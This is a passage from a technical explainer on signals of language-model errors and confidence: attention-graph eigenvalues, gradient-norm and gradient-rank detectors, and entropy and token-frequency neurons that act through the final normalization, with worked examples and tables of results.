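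Averaging each column over the tokens that can attend to it gives 0.70, 0.33, 0.08 and 0.05. These averages form a diagonal matrix D, and the graph's Laplacian is L = D − A. The eigenvalues of a Laplacian usually describe how well connected a graph is. Here they are simply the diagonal entries of L, although computing them can be slow for other graphs, because a token cannot attend to later ones and all entries above the diagonal are therefore zero. Each eigenvalue is the average attention a token receives minus the attention it gives itself. In the example, the eigenvalues are −0.30, 0.23, −0.03 and 0.

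The method, LapEigvals, sorts these values and keeps the largest ones from every head. It then compresses the resulting list and trains a logistic regression on it. In tests on six question sets, the AUROC was 0.79 to 0.89 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.69 to 0.83 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.78 to 0.87 for Phi-3.5. The classifier lost accuracy on new question sets.

Spectral features can distinguish attention patterns that entropy cannot. If every token puts all its weight on one other token, each has an entropy of zero, whether they all attend to the same token or each attends to a different one. The column averages of the attention matrix differ greatly between the two cases, because in the first a single token receives all the weight.

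This extra information has not clearly led to better predictions. For Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA, LapEigvals scored 0.836 in one of the experiments in its own paper, and van Dijk's KL probe scored 0.835 in separate tests. Training a classifier with a separate weight for each head makes a larger difference. In one comparison, which used the logarithm of the attention each token gives itself, summing over heads gave an AUROC of 0.532 for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, while such a classifier reached 0.842. The later SinkProbe experiments, with a different setup, gave 0.678 and 0.827. How the heads are combined, and whether graded answers are available to train the classifier, appears to matter more than which summary describes each head.

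The two detectors also differ in how they treat the first token. This token can attend only to itself, so its self-attention is always 1 and its eigenvalue is never above zero, however strong a sink it is. In the example, token 1 receives the most attention but has the lowest eigenvalue. LapEigvals therefore tends to leave out the start-of-text sink when it keeps only a few values per head, while SinkProbe includes it. SinkProbe's advantage was usually small, for example 0.835 against 0.824 for Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA, so discarding the first token may only slightly reduce a trained detector's performance.

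## Gradient norms: measuring them and what they predict

Attention entropy describes how a model drew on its input, while a gradient norm measures how strongly a chosen output depends on the model's exact weights. If slightly different weights would have given an answer such as "Canberra" a very different probability, the training data may not have been enough to determine the answer. An answer whose probability would hardly change is stable, though it can still be wrong.

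To compute the gradient norm of an answer, a researcher must choose a quantity to differentiate and the weights to differentiate it with respect to. If the quantity is a loss, it also needs a target. During training, the target is the next token of the training text. When a user asks a question, the correct answer is unavailable, so researchers use the model's own answer or a uniform distribution over all tokens as the target. Some instead differentiate a quantity that needs no target, such as output entropy. The choice of quantity or target can determine whether a large gradient norm accompanies uncertainty or confidence.

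### Computing one norm per layer

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the question and its answer together, and keep the activations.
2. Compute a single number from the output, such as the average loss on the answer's tokens.
3. Run the backward pass. For every weight matrix, this produces a gradient matrix of the same shape.
4. For each layer, square all the entries of its gradient matrices, add them up and take the square root.

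The squares of the layers' gradient norms add up to the square of the whole model's gradient norm, so a model with two layers whose norms are 3 and 4 has a total norm of 5. The norm of a layer with more weights includes more squared gradients, which makes raw norms hard to compare between layers of different sizes.

Answer length affects gradient norms, as it does attention entropy. Grünefeld and colleagues differentiate the average probability of the answer's tokens, which gives the average of the tokens' gradients. Two token gradients of length 1 average to a vector of length 1 if they point the same way, 0.71 if they are perpendicular and 0 if they point in opposite directions. The norm of the average therefore reflects how the tokens relate to each other, unlike an average of separate norms. But if all token gradients were perpendicular and equally long, the squared norm for a 20-token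 answer would be a tenth of that for a two-token answer, or ten times as large if the gradients were summed instead of averaged.

A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass over the same text and needs memory for stored activations, but it is still much faster than sampling extra answers. On an H100 GPU, Grünefeld and colleagues measured 0.06 to 0.15 seconds per answer for the gradient norm, compared with 3 to 7 seconds for a version of P(True) that samples five alternative answers and 5 to 11 seconds for semantic entropy with ten samples. Across the comparison methods, the gradient norm was 46 to 107 times faster, not counting the time to generate the original answer.

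### A three-token example

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the model predicts the first. The probabilities could be (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) for a confident prediction or (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) for an uncertain one.

Take the loss on the predicted token, −log p₁. Its gradient with respect to the logits is the vector of probabilities minus the target, which is (1, 0, 0):

- Confident: (−0.1, 0.05, 0.05), with a length of 0.12
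- Doubtful: (−0.6, 0.3, 0.3), with a length of 0.73

Now take the KL divergence between a uniform distribution and the model's prediction. The target becomes (⅓, ⅓, ⅓):

- Confident: (0.57, −0.28, −0.28), with a length of 0.69
- Doubtful: (0.07, −0.03, −0.03), with a length of 0.08

The gradient of the loss grows with doubt, while the gradient of the KL divergence shrinks. Nothing about the model or its predictions has changed, only the quantity that the researcher differentiates. Other choices give other patterns:

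| Quantity differentiated | Confident | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the predicted token | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| Probability of the predicted token | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| KL divergence from uniform | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| Output entropy | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Loss on the second token | 1.31 | 0.86 |

The gradient norm of output entropy does not consistently rise or fall with confidence. It is larger for the confident prediction here, but falls to 0.02 for a nearly certain prediction of (0.998, 0.001, 0.001). A small norm can therefore occur when the model is either nearly certain or almost completely uncertain.

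The last row applies when the second token is correct and the researcher knows it, in which case the confident mistake has the largest gradient in the table. A researcher who doesn't know the correct token has to use the predicted token as the target, and the same mistake then has a gradient of only 0.12, exactly like a confident correct prediction. *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) describes this as saturation, meaning that the gradient of a token's log-probability approaches zero as its probability approaches 1. The paper studies gradients with respect to the input vectors, but the same limit applies to gradients with respect to the weights, since both are computed through the logits by the chain rule.

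To get from the logits to the weights of the last layer, let W be the unembedding matrix and h the hidden state that it multiplies, so that the logits are Wh. The gradient with respect to W has one entry for each pair of a logit and a hidden-state coordinate, and that entry is the product of the logit's derivative and the coordinate. The norm of the whole matrix is then

‖gradient for W‖ = ‖gradient for the logits‖ × ‖h‖

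If h has a length of 10, the gradient norm for the loss on the predicted token is 1.2 for the confident prediction and 7.3 for the doubtful one. If the confident prediction's hidden state were about six times as long, the two norms would be equal. The norm therefore depends on both the shape of the output distribution and the length of the hidden state, which can vary for reasons unrelated to doubt. This matters less at the last layer of most language models, because they normalize the hidden state just before the unembedding.

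### GradNorm and its critics

Earlier work on image classifiers shows both effects. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) introduces GradNorm, a score for flagging images that belong to none of the categories a classifier was trained on. GradNorm is the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of the entries) of the gradient of the KL divergence from uniform with respect to the last layer's weights.

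Familiar images had larger gradients than unfamiliar ones. This fits the example, since the classifier usually made more concentrated predictions for familiar images. When Huang and colleagues used the loss on the predicted class instead, familiar images had smaller gradients. GradNorm averaged an AUROC of 0.86 across four sets of unfamiliar images for a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. The best score based on outputs alone reached 0.83. Using the gradients of all layers lowered GradNorm's result to 0.81.

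For the last layer, the L1 norm also splits into two factors. With C classes, GradNorm is

‖h‖₁ × Σₖ |pₖ − 1/C|

Both factors come from the forward pass, so the score requires no backward pass at all. Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, used this to test where its accuracy came from. They compared GradNorm with the output factor alone and with a product of ‖h‖₁ and "energy", the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits:

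| Average AUROC | Small image sets | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | 0.906 | 0.864 |
| Output factor alone | 0.935 | 0.816 |
| Energy alone | 0.910 | 0.827 |
| ‖h‖₁ × energy | 0.896 | 0.879 |

On the small image sets, the output factor did better alone than with the hidden state. On ImageNet, the hidden state helped, but multiplying it by energy did better than GradNorm on all four sets of unfamiliar images.

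Igoe and colleagues also found that gradients from the last layer revealed unfamiliar inputs better than gradients from the whole network, with an average AUROC of 0.925 compared with 0.787. They designed their score around a task that does require a real mapping from images to classes. The result challenges a common explanation for why gradients should reveal unfamiliar inputs, which is that learning from a new kind of image would require large changes to the layers that extract features. If so, gradients from the whole network should be more informative.

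The formula for GradNorm holds only for the last layer. Gradients in earlier layers of a language model also depend on the later weights and on every token in the text, so they could contain information that h and the output probabilities do not. The critique still provides a useful standard for language models, which is that a gradient norm should predict errors better than scores from the same forward pass.

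### The squared gradient norm as epistemic uncertainty

Grünefeld and colleagues give a gradient norm a more specific meaning. They split the variance of a predicted probability into two parts, much as the formula with mutual information splits entropy. If p is the probability of "Canberra", which depends on the weights θ, the total variance is

E_θ[p(1 − p)] + Var_θ[p]

The expectation is the aleatoric part and Var_θ[p] is the epistemic part. Three steps reduce the epistemic part to a quantity that one model can supply:

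1. **Treat the probability as a linear function near the trained weights θ\*.** A first-order Taylor expansion gives p(θ) ≈ p(θ\*) + gᵀ(θ − θ\*), where g is the gradient of the probability.
2. **Take the variance.** The constant p(θ\*) drops out, which leaves Var_θ[p] ≈ gᵀΣg. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each weight could vary and which weights vary together.
3. **Assume that Σ is isotropic.** Every weight is then equally uncertain and independent of the others, so Σ = σ²I and the variance becomes σ²‖g‖².

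The assumption in step 3 is necessary because the covariance matrix of a model with seven billion weights has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. The constant σ² is unknown but the same for every question, so it doesn't change the ranking of one model's answers, though it does affect comparisons between models, where these estimates failed to transfer. The corresponding aleatoric estimate is p(1 − p) at the trained weights, which requires only the forward pass.

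The isotropic assumption, that every weight has the same variance, can hide differences in uncertainty between questions. Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradient is (0.3, 0.1) for one question and (0.1, 0.3) for another. Both gradients have a squared norm of 0.1, so the method assigns the questions equal uncertainty. If the weights actually have variances of 0.01 and 0.09, the epistemic variances are 0.0018 and 0.0082. The second is more than four times as large because that question's gradient is larger for the weight that training constrained less.

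The two estimates also overlap. When only two tokens are possible, the gradient of p with respect to the logits has length √2 × p(1 − p), which is proportional to the aleatoric estimate. The epistemic estimate combines this gradient with the sensitivity of the logits to the weights.

### Why assume equal uncertainty in every weight

Grünefeld and colleagues defend isotropy partly by arguing that the alternatives are weak. A covariance estimate should use the training data, which even developers of open models rarely release. Substitute data distorts the estimate because the weights that matter for the substitute texts appear well constrained, so the estimate understates uncertainty on those texts.

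They showed this with DistilBERT, a small language model, fine-tuned to sort newsgroup posts by topic. Uncertainty scores that assumed isotropy ranked test posts in almost the same order as reference scores, which used a covariance estimate from all the topics. The Spearman correlation was 0.979 (1 would mean an identical order). Scores using covariance estimates from a single subject area, such as science or computing, had correlations of 0.920 to 0.962 with the reference, and each estimate gave its lowest relative uncertainty to posts from its own area.

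The theoretical argument is that training a large network constrains a few combinations of weights strongly and leaves most of the others almost free. Regularization, which pulls all weights toward zero equally, then determines the uncertainty in most directions. This supports isotropy for most directions, but not necessarily for the strongly constrained combinations, which are the ones that affect predictions on the training data. Gradients for familiar questions may lie largely among these combinations, in which case assuming isotropy would overstate the uncertainty of those questions.

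### Checks on small networks

To test the approximation, Grünefeld and colleagues used networks small enough to compute Var_θ[p] by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws many plausible settings of the weights. They compared the result with the squared gradient norm and with a Laplace approximation, which estimates the covariance from the curvature of the training loss instead of assuming isotropy. The table gives Spearman correlations with the MCMC values for classifying points in a plane and for regression, where the network predicts a number:

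| Problem | Squared gradient norm | Laplace approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes, straight boundary | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Two classes, XOR pattern | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Two classes, concentric rings | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Regression, straight line | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Regression, curve | 0.81 | 0.97 |

Correlations were 0.91 to 0.97 on three problems with more than two classes. The weak result on concentric rings is probably not due to isotropy, since the Laplace approximation did almost as badly. A more likely cause is that both methods treat the probability as a linear function near the trained weights.

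The isotropy assumption clearly failed on the regression curve, where the curvature of the loss was about 15,000 times greater in the most constrained direction than in the least. Accounting for this raised the correlation from 0.81 to 0.97. The classification results are more relevant to language models, which choose among tokens, but classifying points in a plane is still very different from answering a question in English.

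The approximation was expected to improve with model size. On the rings problem, the correlation was 0.97 for a model with 12 parameters, fell as low as 0.66 at about 17,000 and rose to 0.87 at about one million. A second study tested models with up to 67 million parameters and found correlations of at least 0.96 at every size. Its reference values came from variational inference, which here assumed that the weights vary independently. That is half of the isotropy assumption, so the high agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with MCMC. The smallest language model in the question-answering experiments was about 15 times larger than the largest network in these checks.

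### Predicting wrong answers

Grünefeld and colleagues then tested whether the estimates predict errors in four language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, all with weights quantized to 4 bits. For each score, a logistic regression learned to predict correctness from graded answers. The direction of the relationship therefore came from the data, even though the derivation says that a larger norm means more uncertainty. The table gives AUROCs:

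| Question set and model | Epistemic | Aleatoric | Both | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TruthfulQA, average** | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| OLMo 1B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Phi-4 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| **TriviaQA, average** | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
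| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| OLMo 1B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

On average, the gradient norm alone was close to chance on TriviaQA and only slightly better on TruthfulQA. Combining both estimates gave the highest average on TruthfulQA, but P(True) was clearly better on TriviaQA.

As with GradNorm, most of the combination's accuracy came from the output probabilities, here through the aleatoric estimate, which needs no gradient. Adding the gradient-based epistemic estimate did help on TruthfulQA, where it raised the average AUROC by 0.027 (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.054). On TriviaQA the gain was 0.006 and not statistically significant.

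The proposed explanation is that TruthfulQA sets popular misconceptions against true answers, so different plausible weights would favor different answers. TriviaQA tests memorized facts, and a model may have memorized a wrong fact as firmly as a right one. If all plausible weights give the same wrong answer, gradients cannot reveal the error. If this explanation is correct, epistemic uncertainty may be less useful for finding factual errors than researchers have often assumed.

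Differences between models complicate this account. On TruthfulQA, the epistemic estimate was the more useful of the two for Phi-4 and OLMo, but not for either Llama model. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that the Llama models had seen more relevant training data and so had less epistemic uncertainty to detect. Four models are too few to test that, and the averages varied by 0.07 to 0.09 across models and resampled data. On TriviaQA, Phi-4's epistemic estimate scored 0.42 even though the regression could have learned either direction, which suggests that the relationship is unstable rather than reliably reversed.

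The epistemic estimate correlated only weakly with P(True) (−0.10 to −0.27, depending on the model and question set). This could mean that the two complement each other, or that the epistemic estimate is mostly noise.

### Gradient profiles across layers

A single gradient norm for the whole model hides differences between layers. Li, Li and Zhou (2024), in *What Happened in LLM Layers when Trained for Fast vs. Slow Thinking*, measured these differences in ten models, five base models and their instruction-tuned versions. Because they were studying training, they computed gradients of the loss on responses they supplied, not on the models' own answers.

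For each layer, they took the gradients of the matrices that produce queries, keys, values and attention outputs, and computed the nuclear norm of each gradient. This is the sum of its singular values, which measure its strength in different directions. A gradient with singular values of 5 and 0 and one with 3 and 4 both have a Frobenius norm of 5, but their nuclear norms are 5 and 7. For a given Frobenius norm, the nuclear norm is larger when the gradient is spread over more directions.

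In Qwen2-1.5B, the gradient norm for the value matrices changed by an average of 17.3 from one layer to the next when the response to a math question contained only the final answer, compared with 2.4 for a short explanation and 0.64 for a detailed one. Li and colleagues suggest that each step of a detailed explanation makes the next one easier to predict, which lowers the loss and its gradient. Length alone did not explain the difference, since Wikipedia-based responses of different lengths had similar profiles.

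The relationship between gradient norms and correctness depended on the task. When the researchers mixed up sentences from different detailed explanations, the norms clearly increased, by about 70% to 80% on average for the math questions, mostly in the early layers. When they mixed up final answers without explanations, the norms changed by less than 1%. On the Wikipedia tasks, which involved learning facts, correct and irrelevant responses produced almost identical profiles, so the norms did not reveal correctness. A scrambled explanation is also much easier to detect than a fluent one with a single mistake.

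Responses about rarely viewed Wikipedia topics produced much larger gradients than those about popular ones. The norms therefore reflected how familiar the subject was, but not whether the response was correct. This fits the weak TriviaQA results, even though the two experiments took gradients of different quantities.

The shape of the profiles also varied by model family. They typically had two peaks in Gemma 2 models, one in Qwen2 models and no clear peak in Llama 3. A high norm in a particular layer could therefore be normal for one family and unusual for another.

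A classifier trained on a model's own profile can adapt to such differences. *Grad Detect* (2026) trains a classifier on layer-wise gradient features to detect hallucinations and reports gains of 3 to 8 percentage points over confidence scores across eleven models. The last five layers contained over 97% of the useful gradient signal. These layers are closest to the output, so some of that signal may duplicate the output probabilities, as it did in GradNorm.

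### GRADE: rank instead of size

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *GRADE*, also use one feature per layer, but they measure how many directions a gradient occupies instead of how large it is. Their method uses the second matrix of each MLP. Let hₜ be the vector that this matrix multiplies at token t, and let δₜ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the MLP's output there. The gradient for the matrix is a sum over tokens:

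g = Σₜ δₜ hₜᵀ

If the vectors δₜ are all parallel, the sum has a rank of 1, however large it is. If they point in many unrelated directions, the rank is high. GRADE turns this into a score as follows:

1. Choose a quantity to differentiate. The version that runs before the model answers uses the output entropy at the end of the question. The version that runs afterward uses the loss on the model's own response.
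2. In each layer, express the gradient in terms of the vectors hₜ. If these are linearly independent, this step recovers the vectors δₜ.
3. Compute the stable rank of the result, which is the sum of its singular values divided by the largest one. The version that runs after the answer squares the values first.
4. Divide by the stable rank of the vectors hₜ to get the layer's rank ratio.
5. Train a probe on the ratios from all layers to predict whether the model can answer the question.

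For example, singular values of 4, 2, 1 and 1 have a stable rank of 8/4 = 2. Multiplying them by ten leaves the stable rank at 2, so the feature does not measure the size of the gradient. Counting the values above a cutoff would be less reliable. In one example, Wang and colleagues counted 269 directions with one cutoff and 299 with another.

They use gradients because hidden states also reflect style, length and other things that have little to do with whether the model knows the answer. They interpret the gradient as the change in the weights that the answer would require, and the rank ratio as the share of the active directions that this change would involve. But when the target is the model's own response, the gradient describes how to make that response more likely, not how to correct it. The link to missing knowledge therefore doesn't follow from the definition and has to be tested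 empirically.

Dividing the rank of the gradient by the rank of the hidden states mainly reduces the effect of input length. For Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, input length had a correlation of 0.59 with the rank of the hidden states, 0.36 with the rank of the gradient and 0.18 with the ratio. Probes trained on long inputs also worked on short ones, and vice versa, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.84 on three question sets.

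Wang and colleagues tested three models on six question sets. The table compares both versions of GRADE with Align-P, a probe trained on hidden states, using AUROC:

| Question set and model | Align-P | GRADE, before answer | GRADE, after answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.855 | 0.895 | 0.774 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.833 | 0.862 | 0.776 |
| TriviaQA, Gemma-2-9B | 0.799 | 0.932 | 0.818 |
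| HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.806 | 0.810 | 0.857 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.745 | 0.778 | 0.866 |
| HotpotQA, Gemma-2-9B | 0.855 | 0.868 | 0.882 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.766 | 0.767 | 0.893 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.669 | 0.828 | 0.772 |
| GSM8K, Gemma-2-9B | 0.776 | 0.783 | 0.821 |

In each of the 18 combinations of model and question set, the better of GRADE's two versions beat all the main comparison methods. The version that runs before the answer was stronger on simple factual questions, and the other was usually stronger on multi-step questions. The backward pass increased the time per reasoning step by 2% to 3% and memory use by 13% to 21%.

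These AUROCs are much higher than those for the squared gradient norm, but the tasks differ. Wang and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and, on most question sets, kept only the questions that the model got right at least 80% or at most 20% of the time. This removed the borderline cases, which are the hardest to classify. GRADE also trains a neural network on a feature from every layer, while the squared norm is one number. None of the comparison methods used a gradient norm, so we don't know whether the rank of a gradient predicts errors better than its size would in the same probe.

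To test GRADE on the confident errors that output scores miss, Wang and colleagues collected 500 questions to which a model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. GRADE classified 72.6% of them as beyond the model's knowledge, compared with 67.5% for Align-P and 32.8% for a score based on output entropy. A score based on agreement between samples flagged none, as expected, because the questions were chosen for their consistent answers. However, the set contained no questions that the model could answer, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%, and the test does not show how many confident correct answers GRADE would also flag.

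GRADE's accuracy depends on the pattern across layers. Answerable and unanswerable questions had similar rank ratios in every layer, and no single layer separated them consistently. Thresholds on the average ratio, the middle-layer ratio or the last-layer ratio all did clearly worse than the trained probe. Developers therefore have to grade a model's answers and fit a probe for that model before they can treat a high rank ratio as a warning.

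## How the size of the residual stream changes output confidence

Attention entropy and gradient norms correlate with errors, and the direction of the correlation can change between models. In contrast, researchers have found that the size of the residual stream causally affects the model's confidence. The effect occurs through the final normalization, which divides the last token's vector by its size before the unembedding matrix turns it into logits.

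### Dividing by the norm

Llama and Qwen models use a version called RMSNorm. For a vector r with d entries, it computes

RMSNorm(r) = γ ⊙ r / √(‖r‖²/d + ε)

where γ is a learned scale for each entry and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Apart from these constants, the model divides r by its length. GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm, which first subtracts the mean of the entries, then divides by their standard deviation and adds a learned constant vector.

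Because of this division, doubling every entry of r leaves the prediction unchanged. What matters is the vector's composition. Suppose it has two perpendicular parts. The signal part favors "Canberra" over "Sydney", and the unembedding matrix ignores the other part, so that part adds nothing to any logit. If the gap between the two logits is 4 when the vector is all signal, then in general

gap = 4 × signal / √(signal² + ignored²)

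With only these two tokens, the probability of "Canberra" is 1/(1 + e^−gap):

| Signal | Ignored part | Norm | Logit gap | Confidence | Output entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 4.0 | 98.2% | 0.09 nats |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 2.4 | 91.7% | 0.29 nats |
| 8 | 4 | 8.9 | 3.6 | 97.3% | 0.12 nats |

The norm rises at both steps, but confidence falls at the first and rises at the second. At the first step, only the ignored part grows, which increases the divisor and reduces the signal's share to three fifths of what it was. At the second step, the signal itself grows. Growth in these two parts has opposite effects on confidence, and it is impossible to tell from the norm alone which part has grown.

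Adding the ignored part has the same effect as raising the softmax temperature from 1 to 5/3. All the logits shrink by the same factor, so the distribution flattens but the tokens keep their order. With LayerNorm, the order can occasionally change because the learned constant adds to each logit an amount that does not shrink.

### Entropy neurons

Some neurons appear to specialize in changing the ignored part. A neuron is one entry of the vector between an MLP's two matrices. Its activation sets how much of a fixed output vector the MLP adds to the residual stream.

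*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron in the last layer of a retrained GPT-2 Medium that had the 15th largest weights in the model but the least effect on the differences between logits. Training penalizes large weights, so these would normally have shrunk unless the neuron was useful.

When the researchers fixed the neuron's activation at higher values, the divisor in the final normalization and the output entropy both rose sharply, while the rank of the correct token barely changed. They called it an entropy neuron. A neuron in the previous layer, whose output vector points in nearly the opposite direction, lowered both the divisor and the entropy.

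In some cases, raising the entropy neuron's activation lowered entropy instead. One possible reason is that the added activation cancels a component already in the residual stream. If the ignored part of the stream is already −4 along the neuron's direction, adding 4 brings that component to zero and makes the model more confident.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out the mechanism in three steps, starting with GPT-2 Small:

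1. **Find the neurons.** For each neuron in the last layer, they measured how well its output vector aligns with each token's row of the unembedding matrix, and took the variance of these values over the vocabulary. They used the variance because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. Six neurons combined a low variance with large weights.
2. **Find the ignored directions.** A singular value decomposition lists perpendicular directions of the residual stream by how strongly the unembedding matrix amplifies them. GPT-2 Small has 768 such directions, and the amplification drops to almost zero at around the 755th. The last dozen or so form an "effective null space", and the six neurons wrote almost exclusively to it.
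3. **Separate the two routes to the output.** They replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss. Recomputing the divisor gives the neuron's total effect, and holding the divisor at its original value gives its direct effect.

In the worked example, removing the ignored part, which has size 4, raises the gap from 2.4 to 4. If the divisor stayed at 5, the gap would remain 2.4, so the direct effect is zero and the whole effect comes through normalization. In GPT-2 Small, the six neurons' direct effects were much smaller than their total effects. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, direct and total effects did not differ significantly.

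The neurons act as a hedge against confident mistakes. One of the strongest in GPT-2 Small slightly increased the loss when the model's prediction was correct, but prevented very large losses when the model gave a high probability to the wrong token. In one example, the model wrongly gave a high probability to "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activation reduced the loss.

A neuron of this kind is a poor measure of doubt because it can be most active on easy predictions, when the model is unusually confident. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small a passage of 100 tokens twice in a row. During the second copy, the model's output entropy fell because it could predict the text by copying the first, but the neuron became more active. Capping the neuron's activation at its average from the first copy reduced entropy by up to a further 70%, which shows that the neuron had been limiting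 the model's confidence.

Part of this activity came from induction heads, the attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. When the researchers redirected one such head's attention to the first token, which effectively switches the head off, the neuron's activation fell substantially. Redirecting two more heads along with it brought the activation close to its level in the first copy.

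### Token frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that change confidence without relying on normalization. These token frequency neurons move the output toward or away from the distribution of tokens in the training data, in which "the" is common and "Canberra" is rare. That distribution is a sensible default for a model with little other information. In Pythia 410M, whose training data is public, the output was closer to the frequency distribution when output entropy was higher.

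To find token frequency neurons, the researchers took the logarithm of each token's frequency and subtracted the average of these logarithms. For three tokens with frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the result is (0.83, 0.14, −0.96), and using these values as logits reproduces the frequencies. Adding a multiple of this vector to a model's logits favors common tokens, and subtracting it favors rare ones. The researchers then replaced each neuron's activation with its average, first letting the logits change freely and then holding them constant along this direction. For token frequency neurons, holding the logits constant in this way removed much of the effect.

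One neuron in Pythia 410M suppressed common tokens but, unexpectedly, brought the output closer to the frequency distribution. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants. In the three-token example, logits equal to twice the vector give probabilities of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Subtracting the vector once restores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and raises entropy from 0.59 to 0.90 nats.

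The researchers also found such neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B. In GPT-2 Small, entropy neurons affected the distance from the frequency distribution much more than token frequency neurons did. Token frequency neurons act directly on the logits, so they can change a model's confidence with little change in the size of the residual stream.

### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

If entropy neurons work by changing the divisor, holding the divisor constant should disable them. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the divisor in each LayerNorm with a constant equal to the divisor's average at that point in training. They changed one LayerNorm at a time, with further training in between, and left the final normalization until last. As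 a control, they trained copies of the models for the same number of steps with normalization intact.

Without LayerNorm, the models' loss on filtered web text was only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best version with LayerNorm. In GPT-2 Medium, the same three neurons stood out in the original, the control and the version without LayerNorm, and they still wrote mainly to the null space. Replacing their activations with averages lowered output entropy by more than 3% in the original model and by less in the control, but changed neither entropy nor loss in the version without LayerNorm.

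Fixing the divisor also changes what the norm says about confidence. Here is the earlier example with the divisor held at 5:

| Signal | Ignored part | Norm | Confidence, normalized | Confidence, fixed divisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 98.2% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| 8 | 4 | 8.9 | 97.3% | 99.8% |

If the final residual vector is divided by a fixed number instead of being normalized, the part that the unembedding ignores has no effect on confidence, and a stronger signal in the rest always increases it. Doubling the whole vector then doubles the logit gap, whereas it changes nothing under normalization. Two models that differ only in this step can therefore have the same residual norm but different confidence.

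The GPT-2 Medium model without LayerNorm was overconfident. Its average output entropy was 2.53 nats, compared with 2.86 in the original, and its calibration error was 0.034, compared with about 0.019. (The paper prints the last figure as 0.0019, which is outside its own confidence interval.) The disabled neurons probably explain only part of this. In GPT-2 Small, disabling the top three neurons in the control gave about the same entropy as removing LayerNorm, but the losses still differed by about 0.06.

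Results for the largest model, GPT-2 XL, were less clear. Removing LayerNorm lowered its entropy by 0.015 nats, less than the 0.038 from ordinary further training. Baroni and colleagues also report that disabling its entropy neurons changed confidence in the opposite direction from the smaller models, but their paper is inconsistent about which direction that was.

Other architectures can change confidence in the same way if they divide the whole vector by its size. RMSNorm does this, so the mechanism is also available in Llama and Qwen models. Baroni and colleagues also discuss Dynamic Tanh, which replaces normalization and applies tanh(αx) to each entry separately. It has no common divisor, so a large ignored part would not shrink all the logits by the same factor. A rule about norms from a Llama model would therefore have no clear basis in a model that uses Dynamic Tanh.

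### Whether the same mechanism recurs across models

Stolfo and colleagues repeated their ablations on seven models from five families. In every model, some last-layer neurons wrote mainly to the null space and acted partly through normalization, but the size of that part varied:

| Models | Share of entropy neurons' effect through normalization |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, Phi-2, LLaMA2 7B | About 80% |
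| Pythia 410M and 1B, Gemma 2B | About 30–40% |

They also tested GPT-2 Medium and describe its results as broadly consistent.

Training choices may explain some of the variation. Of two versions of Pythia 160M, the one trained with dropout, which randomly zeroes activations, had a more pronounced null space. The type of normalization does not explain the variation, since LLaMA2 7B uses RMSNorm and GPT-2 uses LayerNorm.

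The claim that the unembedding matrix ignores these directions is also only approximately true. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) analyzes them in Pythia-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models and reports that they disproportionately influence predictions. A neuron that writes to these directions could therefore affect particular tokens as well as overall confidence.

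Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, looked for entropy neurons in five models and found that one of the original criteria, large weights, did not apply to all of them. Entropy neurons have unusually large weights in GPT-2 but smaller weights than other neurons in Llama-3-8B. They therefore relied on low variance across the logits and a large share of the output vector in the null space.

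Researchers also partly choose where to draw the boundary of the null space. In GPT-2 Small, Tighidet and colleagues counted 40 directions, while Stolfo and colleagues used 12. In the other four models, Tighidet and colleagues' null space made up exactly 2.34% of the residual stream's dimensions.

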